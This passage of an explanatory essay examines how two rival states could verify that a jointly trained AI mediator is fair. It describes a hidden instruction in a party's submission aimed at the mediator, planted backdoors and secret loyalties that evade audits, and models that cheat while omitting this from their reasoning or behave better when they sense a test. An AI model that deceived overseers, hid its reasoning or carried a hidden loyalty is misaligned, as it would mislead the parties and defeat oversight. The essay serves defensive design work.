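**The system prompt** is the standing set of instructions the model reads before each case, similar to the handbook in the American Arbitration Association's system. One added sentence, such as "where gauge readings conflict, prefer the upstream station", could tilt dozens of findings towards A. The signed list should therefore include the full prompt, the settings that control how the model writes its answers and any tools it can use. Both states should be able to read all of it, and the attestation report should include its fingerprint. Cankaya would likewise require developers to commit to everything surrounding a model as well as the model itself.

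**Added documents.** If the mediator can search the web or an open library, B can publish a slanted rainfall study and wait for the mediator to find it. A closed library prevents this if both states sign every document in it. The submissions are harder to control because neither state may read the other's. B could hide an instruction in its submission, such as one telling the mediator to disregard A's reservoir data. The states could agree on a standard form that puts numbers in fixed fields. Inside the guarded room, a program both states have approved could then search any free text for instructions and report only whether it found any. The program might miss a cleverly worded instruction, so the form should allow as little free text as possible. Each state should also publish a commitment to its submission before the session, so that neither can revise it after learning something about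 the other's.

**A substituted model.** An operator might pass attestation with the certified weights and then answer with different ones. Re-running the session in the sealed room would expose this if the arithmetic is repeatable. For a busy service, the operator's rival could check a random sample of answers, as it might with training steps. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's design, calculates that 300 clean checks put the share of false answers below 1% with 95% confidence. That is too weak for the river dispute, which a single false answer could settle. But the mediator will make only a handful of proposals, so the states can re-run all of them before opening any.

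A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because a faulty memory chip can also change an answer. The parties should agree in advance on what happens after a mismatch, for instance two more runs on different servers and then a joint inspection. Otherwise the state that dislikes the proposal will blame any mismatch on sabotage, while the other will blame it on faulty hardware.

**Later updates.** The states will eventually want to correct an error or add a new treaty to the library, and each update is another opportunity to introduce favouritism. For their own hardware, Aarne and Petrie consider updates that need the approvers' consensus, approvals that expire and a basic set of rules to fall back on. A rule for the river mediator could borrow from this:

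1. Any change to the weights, prompt, library, settings or software counts as an update, even if it alters only one character.
2. The state that proposes it gives the other every changed file and a written reason.
3. Both have 60 days to repeat the checks that the change affects. New weights require a full replay and a new round of tests, while a new document needs only a reading.
4. The update takes effect when both have signed, and never while a case is open. Silence counts as a refusal.
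5. Until then, the last version that both signed stays in use.

Approval of the old version should not expire. An expiry date would put pressure on both states to keep the mediator up to date, but it would also let either state get rid of the mediator by refusing to renew it. State A might do that because it is upstream and can hold back water while the two argue.

Urgent security repairs need a separate rule, because B could use a veto to protect a weakness it was exploiting, and A could disguise a biased change as a repair if it were able to install one alone. A safer rule would let either state suspend the mediator but not change it. The last agreed shares of the river would stay in force during a suspension, so neither state could gain much water by stopping the mediator.

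## What open weights let each side check

The states can use a guarded room to prove which mediator is running, but not that it is fair. Each state will want to examine the model for itself, and how much it can find out depends on what it receives.

| What a state receives | What it can test | Who learns what it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Query access: it sends questions and gets answers | The proposals for invented cases | Whoever runs the server |
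| The weights | As many cases as it likes, the probability of each answer, the effect of further training, and the model's internal activity | Nobody else |
| The full training materials: weights, data, code, logs and saved states | All of this, plus what the data contains, whether the training repeats exactly, and when a bias first appeared | Nobody else |

If A sends 300 questions about dry years to a server that B's engineers run, B learns that A is worried about droughts. With the weights on its own computers, A can ask those questions privately, and can even test what the mediator would propose if A revealed its true minimum. With the training data, A can search for articles by B's water ministry without telling anyone why.

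A and B share the fine-tuning materials because they wrote the specification together, but they may know much less about the starting model.

### Fully open models

Some developers publish nearly everything. One is Apertus, a Swiss public project led by the universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) say that a fully open model should disclose its weights, data, code, training recipes and values. Apertus's values are in a published charter that guided part of the training, so either state could read it and object to a sentence. The project also released the model as it stood after each stage of post-training. State A could run its river cases on every version and see at which stage a slant first appeared.

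Ai2, an American non-profit, publishes its Olmo models in a similar way. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement of November 2025, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model narrowed the gap to the best open-weight models of its size while training on about a sixth as much text. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 added Olmicro, five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They are probably too small to mediate, but researchers can restart training from a saved state, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

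An open release can still have gaps. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, published the weights, checkpoints and logs of its Prelude 9B model on 2 December. But GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) reports that the consortium was still preparing the data from the final training phase for release. A dishonest trainer might well tamper with that phase, since changes made late in training fade less than earlier ones.

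Outsiders have used the Olmo materials to trace a model's skills to parts of its training text. Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, estimated how strongly documents in the pretraining text influenced Olmo 3's results on tests of social and scientific reasoning. The estimates for single documents were too noisy to use, so the study grouped the text into 576 combinations of topic and format. The two skills drew on clearly different parts of the text, and Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* adds that writing full of dialogue mattered most for social reasoning. As a partial check, the researchers made the model forget influential topics such as literature, which harmed its social reasoning more than forgetting randomly chosen text did. A could use this method to find which kinds of writing make a model favour upstream states, but would probably miss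 a few hundred planted documents.

Tracing can be more precise in post-training, which uses far less data. Ai2 reports that Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, traced unwanted behaviour in Olmo to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes.

Deleting the suspicious examples may not be enough, though. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that a model inherits from the "teacher" model that wrote its training answers, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Dropping certain small sets of prompts did not remove these two traits, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. Engels and Nanda still don't know what in the data carries the traits. If an AI model writes any of A and B's examples, the specification should name that model, and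 both states should vet it as carefully as the starting model.

### Models that publish only their weights

Most developers disclose much less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models remain less capable than the best models released with only their weights.

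The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models with the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, they would fill 3 terabytes, which a government could handle but a farmers' association probably couldn't.

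If A were China, a lead of about three months would probably not justify B starting from its rival's model. A model's nationality is a poor guide to which side it favours, but A would know more about this one than B. Both could download the weights, while A might also be able to get access to the training data, the earlier versions and the engineers who know the model's quirks.

If A and B were China and the United States, each would have reason to reject the other's models, and a neutral model such as Apertus would be weaker. They could instead fine-tune one model from each country on the same specification and give both models the same cases. A large gap between the models' proposals would show that at least one starting model was affecting the result, but not which one.

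### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some kinds of model can contain backdoors that a state couldn't find even with the weights and ample computing power.

In one example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

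An inspector receives a model and has to say whether it came from an honest training procedure or one that plants a backdoor. The backdoor is called undetectable if no inspector with a realistic amount of computing time can do noticeably better than guessing. The inspector can only ask the model questions in the black-box version of this test, but sees every weight in the white-box version.

The black-box result covers any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. The dishonest trainer builds a checker for digital signatures into the model. The checker reads part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the model's answer only if the signature is valid. In the river dispute, B might hide a signature in the last digits of 400 reservoir readings. A could test the mediator for years without producing a valid signature by chance. The result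 assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. Someone who read the weights might notice the checker, because this construction doesn't hide it, but still couldn't produce a valid signature.

The white-box results cover only simple networks with one hidden layer. One type multiplies the input by lists of random numbers and takes the cosine of each result. Training then sets the weight of each cosine. The dishonest trainer follows this procedure on the agreed data, but chooses the supposedly random numbers so that adding a secret key to any input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, this flips the sign of every cosine and changes a yes to a no.

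Telling these numbers from truly random ones is as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, or lattices. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. A similar construction works for neural networks that replace negative values with zero instead of taking cosines. It relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of points, all connected to one another, in a large random graph.

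So inspecting weights can't be a general guarantee, because every practical test fails on these models. This doesn't prove that anyone can hide a backdoor equally well in a modern language model. The cosine backdoor is also weaker than it sounds, because people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

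Later work extends the theorem to larger models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers neural networks of any kind and, under a further assumption, language models. Its result holds only if honest trainers also scramble their finished models, and A and B can refuse a scrambled model. Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. If the compression is strong, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell a backdoored network from an honest one. The backdoor's key lets its holder change an input a great deal while hardly changing the output. Ordinary language models aren't built this way, so for A and B the theorem is mainly a reason not to treat a clean inspection as proof that a model has no backdoor.

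### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence that removes backdoors without first detecting them, so it works even against undetectable ones. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

Their example is a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose it keeps only the last digit of each result and you want 3 + 5. You pick a random number, say 7, and use the program to compute 3 + 7, which gives 0, and 5 − 7, which gives 8. You then use it to compute 0 + 8, which gives 8. The program never computes 3 + 5 directly, so an error in that sum does no harm. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

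Similar methods provably work when the correct answers closely follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. A and B need a mediator because they have no such formula for dividing the river fairly.

A cruder defence is to make the input less precise. Rounding every reservoir reading to the nearest 1% would destroy a signature hidden in the last digits. But according to the 2022 paper, this works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. An attacker who knew the rounding rule could encode the signature in larger changes to the readings.

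Further training may not remove a backdoor either. The same paper proves that anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that ordinary training steps no longer change it. A and B would notice if their fine-tuning had no effect, but a developer might find a way to protect only the part that holds the backdoor from training.

Another approach is to detect the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker receives a random input as the trigger and alters an honest function so that its answer changes on the trigger but on no more than a small fraction *ε* of all inputs. The defender then receives either the honest function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which pair it received.

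With unlimited computing power, the defender can almost always win if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible way. With realistic computing power, the defender can win for any type of function that a computer can learn efficiently but, under certain cryptographic assumptions, not for programs in general. These results assume a random trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender might have no way to tell which function was the original. B would choose its own trigger, so A can't rely on this defence.

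### Why the starting weights and data still matter

Verified training, in which A and B can confirm every step, avoids the theorem only if the random numbers can be trusted too. The white-box backdoors change only those numbers, so a trainer could prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still deliver a backdoored model. Goldwasser et al. (2022) therefore say that the verifier must supply the random numbers, the trainer must prove that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, must draw them together.

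The seed that A and B drew together does this for the fine-tuning, but not for a starting model whose developer drew the initial random weights long before the talks. The Training Witnesses system has the same limit, because Liu and Sharma assume the verifier already has a starting state it can trust.

A fully open model lets the states check earlier stages of training, but this takes a lot of computing. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. Repeating that would take about 1,600 times as much computing as OPEN-1B, the pretraining run that Gensyn made exactly repeatable. Even a perfect replay would start from random numbers that the developer chose. To rule out tampering with those numbers, A and B would have to draw the initial weights together and train from scratch.

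The theory is more encouraging about bad training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter only through the answers attached to training examples. The paper proves that if training can teach the model to recognise a trigger, a defender can teach a second model to recognise it using no more examples than the attacker did. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof, and Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

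So B couldn't use its answers alone to plant a trigger rule that was cryptographically impossible to recover. But to recover the rule, A would need to know which examples contain the trigger. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who designs the wording of the examples around a secret, so the states still need to read each other's data.

### Rehearsing against a copy

Anyone with a copy of the mediator can test submissions on it before filing one. B could write 1,000 versions of its submission, pair each with a guess at A's, and file the one that wins the most water. If wording affected the proposal as much as the random seed does, the best version would gain B about 1.6 percentage points more than the average one. Ai2's *What a crowdsourced game revealed about steering Olmo 3* reports that players of a public game built on the model found unexpected behaviours they could exploit. A water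 ministry would have far more reason than those players to look for such behaviours.

If states A and B have equal access to the mediator's weights, both can rehearse their submissions on a copy, much as lawyers already study how a judge has ruled. If both do, some of their gains will cancel out, but the state with more computers, or with spies who know what the other will submit, will still do better.

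The states could instead keep the weights secret until the talks are over. The trainer would publish a commitment to the weights before the talks, and each state would examine them before the agreement took effect. This is meant to prevent rehearsal, but both states have the training files and could train the mediator themselves. A state that disliked the proposal could also claim to have found a bias in the weights.

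It would be better for both states to commit to their submissions before they draw the seed, train the mediator, replay the training and run their tests. Neither could then change its submission after seeing the final weights. Each could still practise on versions trained with other seeds, and some tricks would carry over to the final mediator. To weaken those tricks, a program both states have approved could reword each submission 100 times, and the mediator could average its proposals. If the effects of wording were independent across rewordings, averaging would shrink them to about a tenth, but it would not remove the effect of a misleading choice of facts.

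A copy of the model can also expose secrets after the session. B knows its own submission and the proposal, so it can run the copy with different guesses at A's submission and see which ones produce the same proposal. If a proposal of 52% appeared only when A's minimum was between 46% and 48%, B would learn roughly how little A would accept. Equal access lets A do the same to B. Limiting proposals to whole percentages would make these guesses less precise, and the secrets lose most of their value if A and B sign the deal. But if they reject it and keep negotiating, each will know more about the other's limits than the other agreed to reveal.

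## Testing the finished mediator for favouritism

A can test for favouritism before the talks begin, using the same copy of the mediator that B uses to rehearse its submission. These tests directly address the fifth claim, that the result does not favour one side, and can catch a bias whatever its source.

### The swap test

A swap test gives the mediator the same case twice, with the parties' identities exchanged the second time, and compares the proposals. In an invented case about a dry year, there are old canals upstream and a growing city downstream. When A is the upstream state, the mediator proposes a 53% share for it. When B is upstream instead and all the other facts stay the same, the mediator proposes only 51% for B, so exchanging the names has lowered the upstream share by two points.

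A mediator that always adds one point to A's share would produce this result. The extra point raises the upstream share in the first version and lowers it in the second, so the shift between versions is twice the bias.

A single pair proves little, because models also react to trivial changes in wording. Suppose the shift averages 2 points but varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 10 points. The number of pairs the states need is

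*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 10 / 2)² = 196

With 196 pairs, the average shift has a standard error of 10/√196, or about 0.71 points. The states would fail the mediator if the average shift were more than 1.96 standard errors (1.4 points) from zero, which would happen to a fair mediator 5% of the time. The true shift of 2 points is 0.84 standard errors beyond that limit, so the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting the three-point bias in the original river example, which produces a six-point shift, would take about 22 pairs, while detecting a half-point bias would take 784.

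A mediator that passes with 196 pairs could still have a two-point shift, since the test misses one in five shifts of that size. The states could set a stricter standard, requiring the whole 95% confidence interval for the average shift to lie within one point of zero. With about 1,540 pairs, the interval extends half a point either side of the measured average, and a fair mediator would pass 95% of the time.

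These figures assume that the pairs are independent. Abboud and colleagues, who swapped the countries in their conflict scenarios, built 800 pairs per model from 61 templates. They calculated their margins of error by resampling the templates rather than the pairs. If A writes ten stories and varies the numbers in each to make 196 pairs, those pairs may contain little more information than ten would.

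The states also need to know how much the proposals vary when nothing important changes. Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening line of some prompts and kept the countries the same. For real rivals, the two answers differed by an average of 2.5 points on their 15-point scale of unevenness, compared with 3.8 points when they swapped the countries. About two-thirds of the apparent bias was therefore ordinary inconsistency. Their score counts every difference as positive, so the inconsistency adds up. The river test has an advantage because random shifts towards A and towards B cancel out.

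### When the parties are not mirror images

A is upstream of B, so the swapped version in every swap test reverses their real positions on the river. If the mediator knows the geography, it may treat that version as a mistake.

Abboud and colleagues found that two Qwen models rejected a scenario for only one country in 22% and 14% of pairs involving real rivals. Telling the models to accept the stated facts made these rejections rarer and lowered the bias scores. A and B could include the same instruction or set their cases on an invented river.

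In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models rival national accounts of 109 historical events and asked which was correct. For events involving the United States and China, they also swapped the labels, so that China's name was on the American account and vice versa. Qwen 2.5 never called both accounts wrong when the labels were correct, but did so 67% of the time when they were swapped. Llama 4's rate rose from 26% to 76%. This part of the study had only 14 events, but it suggests that when a swap makes the text false, the test may measure the model's confusion instead of its favouritism.

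The river test must exchange every dam, city and ministry along with the names of the two states, because a model may recognise the states from these details. When Abboud and colleagues hid only the countries' names, another model could still identify both rivals in about 44% of cases. Hiding capitals, leaders and well-known places as well cut this to about 10%.

Even a perfect swap can't detect favouritism that works through a party's position. Suppose the mediator always uses the upstream gauge's reading when two readings conflict. This rule would help B if B were upstream, so the swap test would show no shift. But A is upstream on the real river, so the rule helps A every time. A and B can look for such rules by testing the mediator on the invented disputes they attached to the principles, because they agreed on a range of acceptable answers for each. They can also change one fact at a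 time. If the specification gives both populations equal weight, adding a million people to A should raise A's share by as much as adding a million to B raises B's.

### Looking for a rare trigger

Suppose a backdoor adds four points to B's share, but only when a submission contains a feature found in one case in 10,000. The chance that *n* random cases all lack the feature is (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. So the states need about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

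Even then, they probably wouldn't notice it, because four extra points in one case fall within the ordinary variation of ten points and hardly change the average of 30,000 cases. A would do better to guess the feature and test two copies of each case, one with the feature and one without. With the same variation between cases, 49 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a four-point effect.

Testing 1,000 suspicious features this way would take 49,000 pairs. About 50 harmless features would fail by chance at the 5% level, and a second round on new cases would cut that to two or three. Computers can handle that many tests, but A still has to think of the right feature, and no list of guesses will include a valid digital signature hidden in 400 reservoir readings.

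### Published tests of even-handedness

AI developers already run related tests on their own models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair asked for similar help from opposing political viewpoints, such as one case for Democratic health policy and one for Republican. A model graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough. The scores were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for its Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5, and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

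The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test. GPT-5 agreed with its judgments of even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked. A mediator could disadvantage B in the same way, by politely acknowledging B's argument and then ignoring it.

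OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with five questions on each of about 100 topics. The questions on each topic range from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grader checked the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage and the model presenting political opinions as its own. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

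OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because people seldom ask politically slanted questions, whereas every question to the river mediator is political.

Both companies concentrated on American politics and graded prose. A model can write equally good essays for A and B and still give A more water. A high score is therefore a reason to consider a starting model, but it is weak evidence of how the model would divide this river.

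The tests by Abboud and colleagues come closer because they name two countries in conflict. Averaged over seven models, most one-sided results favoured Ukraine over Russia, South Korea over North Korea and the United States over China. Some of these leanings shrank when the researchers hid the names from the grader, so part of the bias may have been the grader's. The models also favoured one invented country, Aurelia, over another, Ferrum, in about three-quarters of the one-sided results. One grader even had a preference between the placeholders "Country X" and "Country Y". So even if A and B hide their names from the mediator, they should run every case twice, swapping the labels the second time.

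Asking a model to be fair doesn't seem to help much. When Salnikov and colleagues added an instruction to be unbiased, GPT-4o mini's preference for the American account over the Chinese one barely changed, from 81% to 83%.

### An audit of models with secret loyalties

Most tests of even-handedness look for bias that nobody tried to hide. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) instead tested whether auditors who could only question a model would find a secret loyalty in it. The models were versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each encouraged extreme actions that would help one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views in that politician's favour. The models did this in about 70% of conversations with such users, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

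The auditors tried five fixed methods: asking the model directly, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of a supposedly private scratchpad, removing the chat format, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. They made 30 attempts with each method on each model at each of the first four levels of knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Detection by the fixed methods |
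|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Also when this loyalty appears, but not whom it favours | 0% |
| 4 | Whom it favours, but not when it appears | 0% to 17%, depending on the method and model |
| 5 | Both | 18% on the 7-billion-parameter model |

At level 4, only 21 of the 450 attempts on these three models succeeded, or just under 5%. Direct questions worked best, and the private scratchpad never revealed anything.

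Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with a model. Its scores did not reliably separate the loyal models from ordinary ones at the first four levels. At the fifth level, human reviewers saw the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the loyal models, but they also saw answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations with an ordinary version of the smallest model. An auditor who hadn't tested the ordinary version might have accused the wrong model.

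Swapping the politician's name gave clearer evidence. Using the fixed methods at level 5, the auditors got the 7-billion-parameter model to reveal its loyalty in 18% of attempts when they named the politician it favoured, and in 4% to 8% when they named one of four others.

Screening the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger took random samples of 100 training conversations and asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the top rating came from the harmful part. This fell to three of five when 6.25% was harmful and one of three at 3.125%. Models trained on these three mixtures still had the loyalty, but at level 4 the fixed methods found it in at most about 3% of attempts.

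These numbers are tiny, and the screening missed a lot. A sample of 100 with 12.5% harmful data should contain about 12 harmful conversations, so more than half probably didn't get the top rating. But one correct warning is enough to start an investigation, and A and B can screen all 10,000 of their examples.

Their task would also be harder because a planted river case would look ordinary, whereas encouragement of political violence is alarming wherever it appears. A screening model asked only whether a case is "concerning" would probably miss it, so the model should instead compare each award with the agreed principles. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could design data to get past a screen, so the model can't replace the states' own reviewers.

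### When each side already has a suspect

A and B start at about level 4, because each suspects that the mediator favours the other. They also know that favouritism would give the favoured party a larger share of the river. The fixed methods were mostly attempts to make the model talk about its loyalty, but A can simply measure the proposals.

Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of a possible beneficiary and a possible activating condition, but say that this becomes impractical when both lists are long. In the river dispute, the list of beneficiaries is short. Testing two states under 100 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 4,000 conversations, which is easily manageable. The states should also test a few other possible beneficiaries, such as the trainer or a neighbouring country that buys A's hydropower, in case both suspect the wrong party.

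A loyalty is also useless to B unless it affects the real mediation, so realistic river cases are the right place to look for one. But B writes one of the two submissions and can put the trigger in it. A can test the mediator with the exact text of its own submission but has to guess what B will write. Knowing that B is the suspect makes the search much smaller, but A still has to find the trigger.

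Neither state should treat a confession as proof. Models under pressure often report hidden objectives they don't have, because that is the answer the questioner is looking for. In Lamerton and Roger's tests of the fixed methods, the grader flagged 106 apparent revelations, but people who checked them against the actual loyalty found only 71 to be genuine. A wouldn't know the actual loyalty, so it should check any confession with a swap test, and perhaps by examining the model's internals.

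### The mediator's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In a real mediation, this text would contain both states' secrets and have to stay in the guarded room, but in test cases both states can read all of it. If the upstream share falls from 53% to 51% after a swap, they can look for the first step where the reasoning differs between the two versions. The mediator may have called the same gauge reading "reliable" in one version and "disputed" in the other.

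However, the reasoning may leave out what decided the answer, and training can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. In a small training run not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also acted on the written reasoning. Words connected with cheating became 61% rarer, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without this pressure, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

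A and B might easily make the same mistake by penalising favouritism in the mediator's reasoning. A grader who reads "this would help our ally B" there will want to mark the answer down, but that could teach the mediator to favour B without writing it down. The specification should therefore let graders see only the proposal and its public explanation. If the reasoning reveals favouritism, the states should look for the cause in the data or the starting model rather than train the mediator to stop mentioning it.

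Starting models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning, and the better a model is at this, the weaker its reasoning is as evidence. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at it, which nobody knew when the model was released because the test for it didn't exist yet.

The states can at least check whether the written reasoning affects the proposal. They could delete a step or change a rainfall figure, then let the mediator continue from there. If the proposal never changes, the written reasoning probably doesn't produce it. They should also recompute any arithmetic in the explanation.

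### Committing to secret tests

If the trainer knows the test questions, it can train the mediator to pass. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) shows how easy this would be with a public test. It used 3,240 new pairs of prompts, written in the categories of Anthropic's test, to make a model more even-handed. The aim was legitimate, but a dishonest trainer could use the same method to make a mediator even-handed on American health policy and leave it biased about rivers.

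Each state should therefore write its own tests and keep them secret until the weights are final. Neither should be free to write them afterwards, because both will have the weights and could look for cases that give the result they want. If results vary by 10 points between cases, A could run 10,000 pairs on a perfectly fair mediator, keep the 200 that look worst for A, and present an average shift of about 24 points towards B. Commitments prevent both kinds of cheating:

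1. The states agree on the format, the number of pairs, the scoring rule and the limit for passing. The format requires both versions of a case to be identical except for the exchanged identities, which a simple program can check.
2. Each state writes its test cases and publishes a commitment to them before the states draw the seed.
3. The trainer trains the mediator, the states replay the training, and all three confirm the fingerprint of the final weights.
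4. Each state reveals its cases, and the other checks them against the commitment.
5. Both states run all the cases on their own computers. With repeatable arithmetic they should get identical proposals, so they can't disagree about the results.

A state that refuses to reveal its tests should lose the right to object based on them. Each state may publish only one commitment per round, since otherwise it could commit to 20 sets of tests and reveal whichever suited it. B might secretly give its own tests to the trainer, but that wouldn't weaken A's tests, so each state's confidence depends only on the tests it wrote itself.

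Abboud and colleagues took a similar precaution when they developed their grader. They set aside 179 labelled pairs until they had fixed the grader's instructions, then scored those pairs once.

Secret tests also have to look like real cases. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports a quick experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an extra line at the start mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. If the mediator can recognise a test, its behaviour there may reveal little about how it will behave in the real session. It helps that test cases can use the same standard form as A and B's submissions. The states should also fill in the test cases as carefully as real ones, including the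 dull appendices.

Once a state has revealed its tests, the trainer can train on them, so a retrained mediator needs new tests. Each state could commit to several sets at the start and reveal one set per round. The agreement should also limit the number of rounds. If each round has an 80% chance of catching a biased mediator and the trainer keeps submitting equally biased ones, the chance that one of them passes within five rounds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

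## Looking inside the model for a hidden loyalty

Behavioural tests can catch a hidden loyalty only if a test case brings it out. When Lamerton and Roger limited auditors to questioning a model, the auditors mostly missed its hidden loyalty. The mediator's written reasoning may not help much either. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. So A and B have good reason to examine what happens inside the mediator as well.

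As the mediator reads a submission, each of its layers turns every word fragment into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Both states hold the weights, so both can record these numbers while the mediator works on a case, but it is hard to find out what they mean.

### Tools for reading activations

A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total counts as a yes. To build a probe for favouritism, A could tell a copy of the mediator to favour B in some cases and to be fair in others, record the activations both times, and let a program find the weights that best separate the two. Probes take so little compute that they can run on every word of a session. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* described probes that detect in real time when a model is gaming its grading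 instead of doing its task.

However, a probe learns only from the examples it gets. A's probe might learn to recognise the instruction to favour B, which a mediator with a trained loyalty would never receive.

Even when a probe detects a problem, it doesn't provide a way to fix it. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing their activations along a direction taken from a published probe method. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but A wouldn't know the trigger.

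A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each *f* is that feature's strength. At any moment, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. Suppose a feature that stands for unreliable sources became strong whenever the mediator read B's gauge data, but stayed at zero for the same data under A's name. That would point to the step where the mediator starts to treat the two states differently.

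*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of these tools, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. The method trains two copies of the model under study. One copy turns activations into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. The more closely the rebuilt activations match the originals, the more information the text must contain.

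They used the tool on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. A and B could trace a slant in the mediator back to its training data in the same way.

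The tool can also help show whether the mediator recognises a test. On 10 of 16 standard evaluations, the tool's descriptions indicated in more than 5% of transcripts that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. In seven of those ten evaluations, the model never wrote that it thought so. If the states' invented cases produced similar descriptions, the states could make the cases more realistic.

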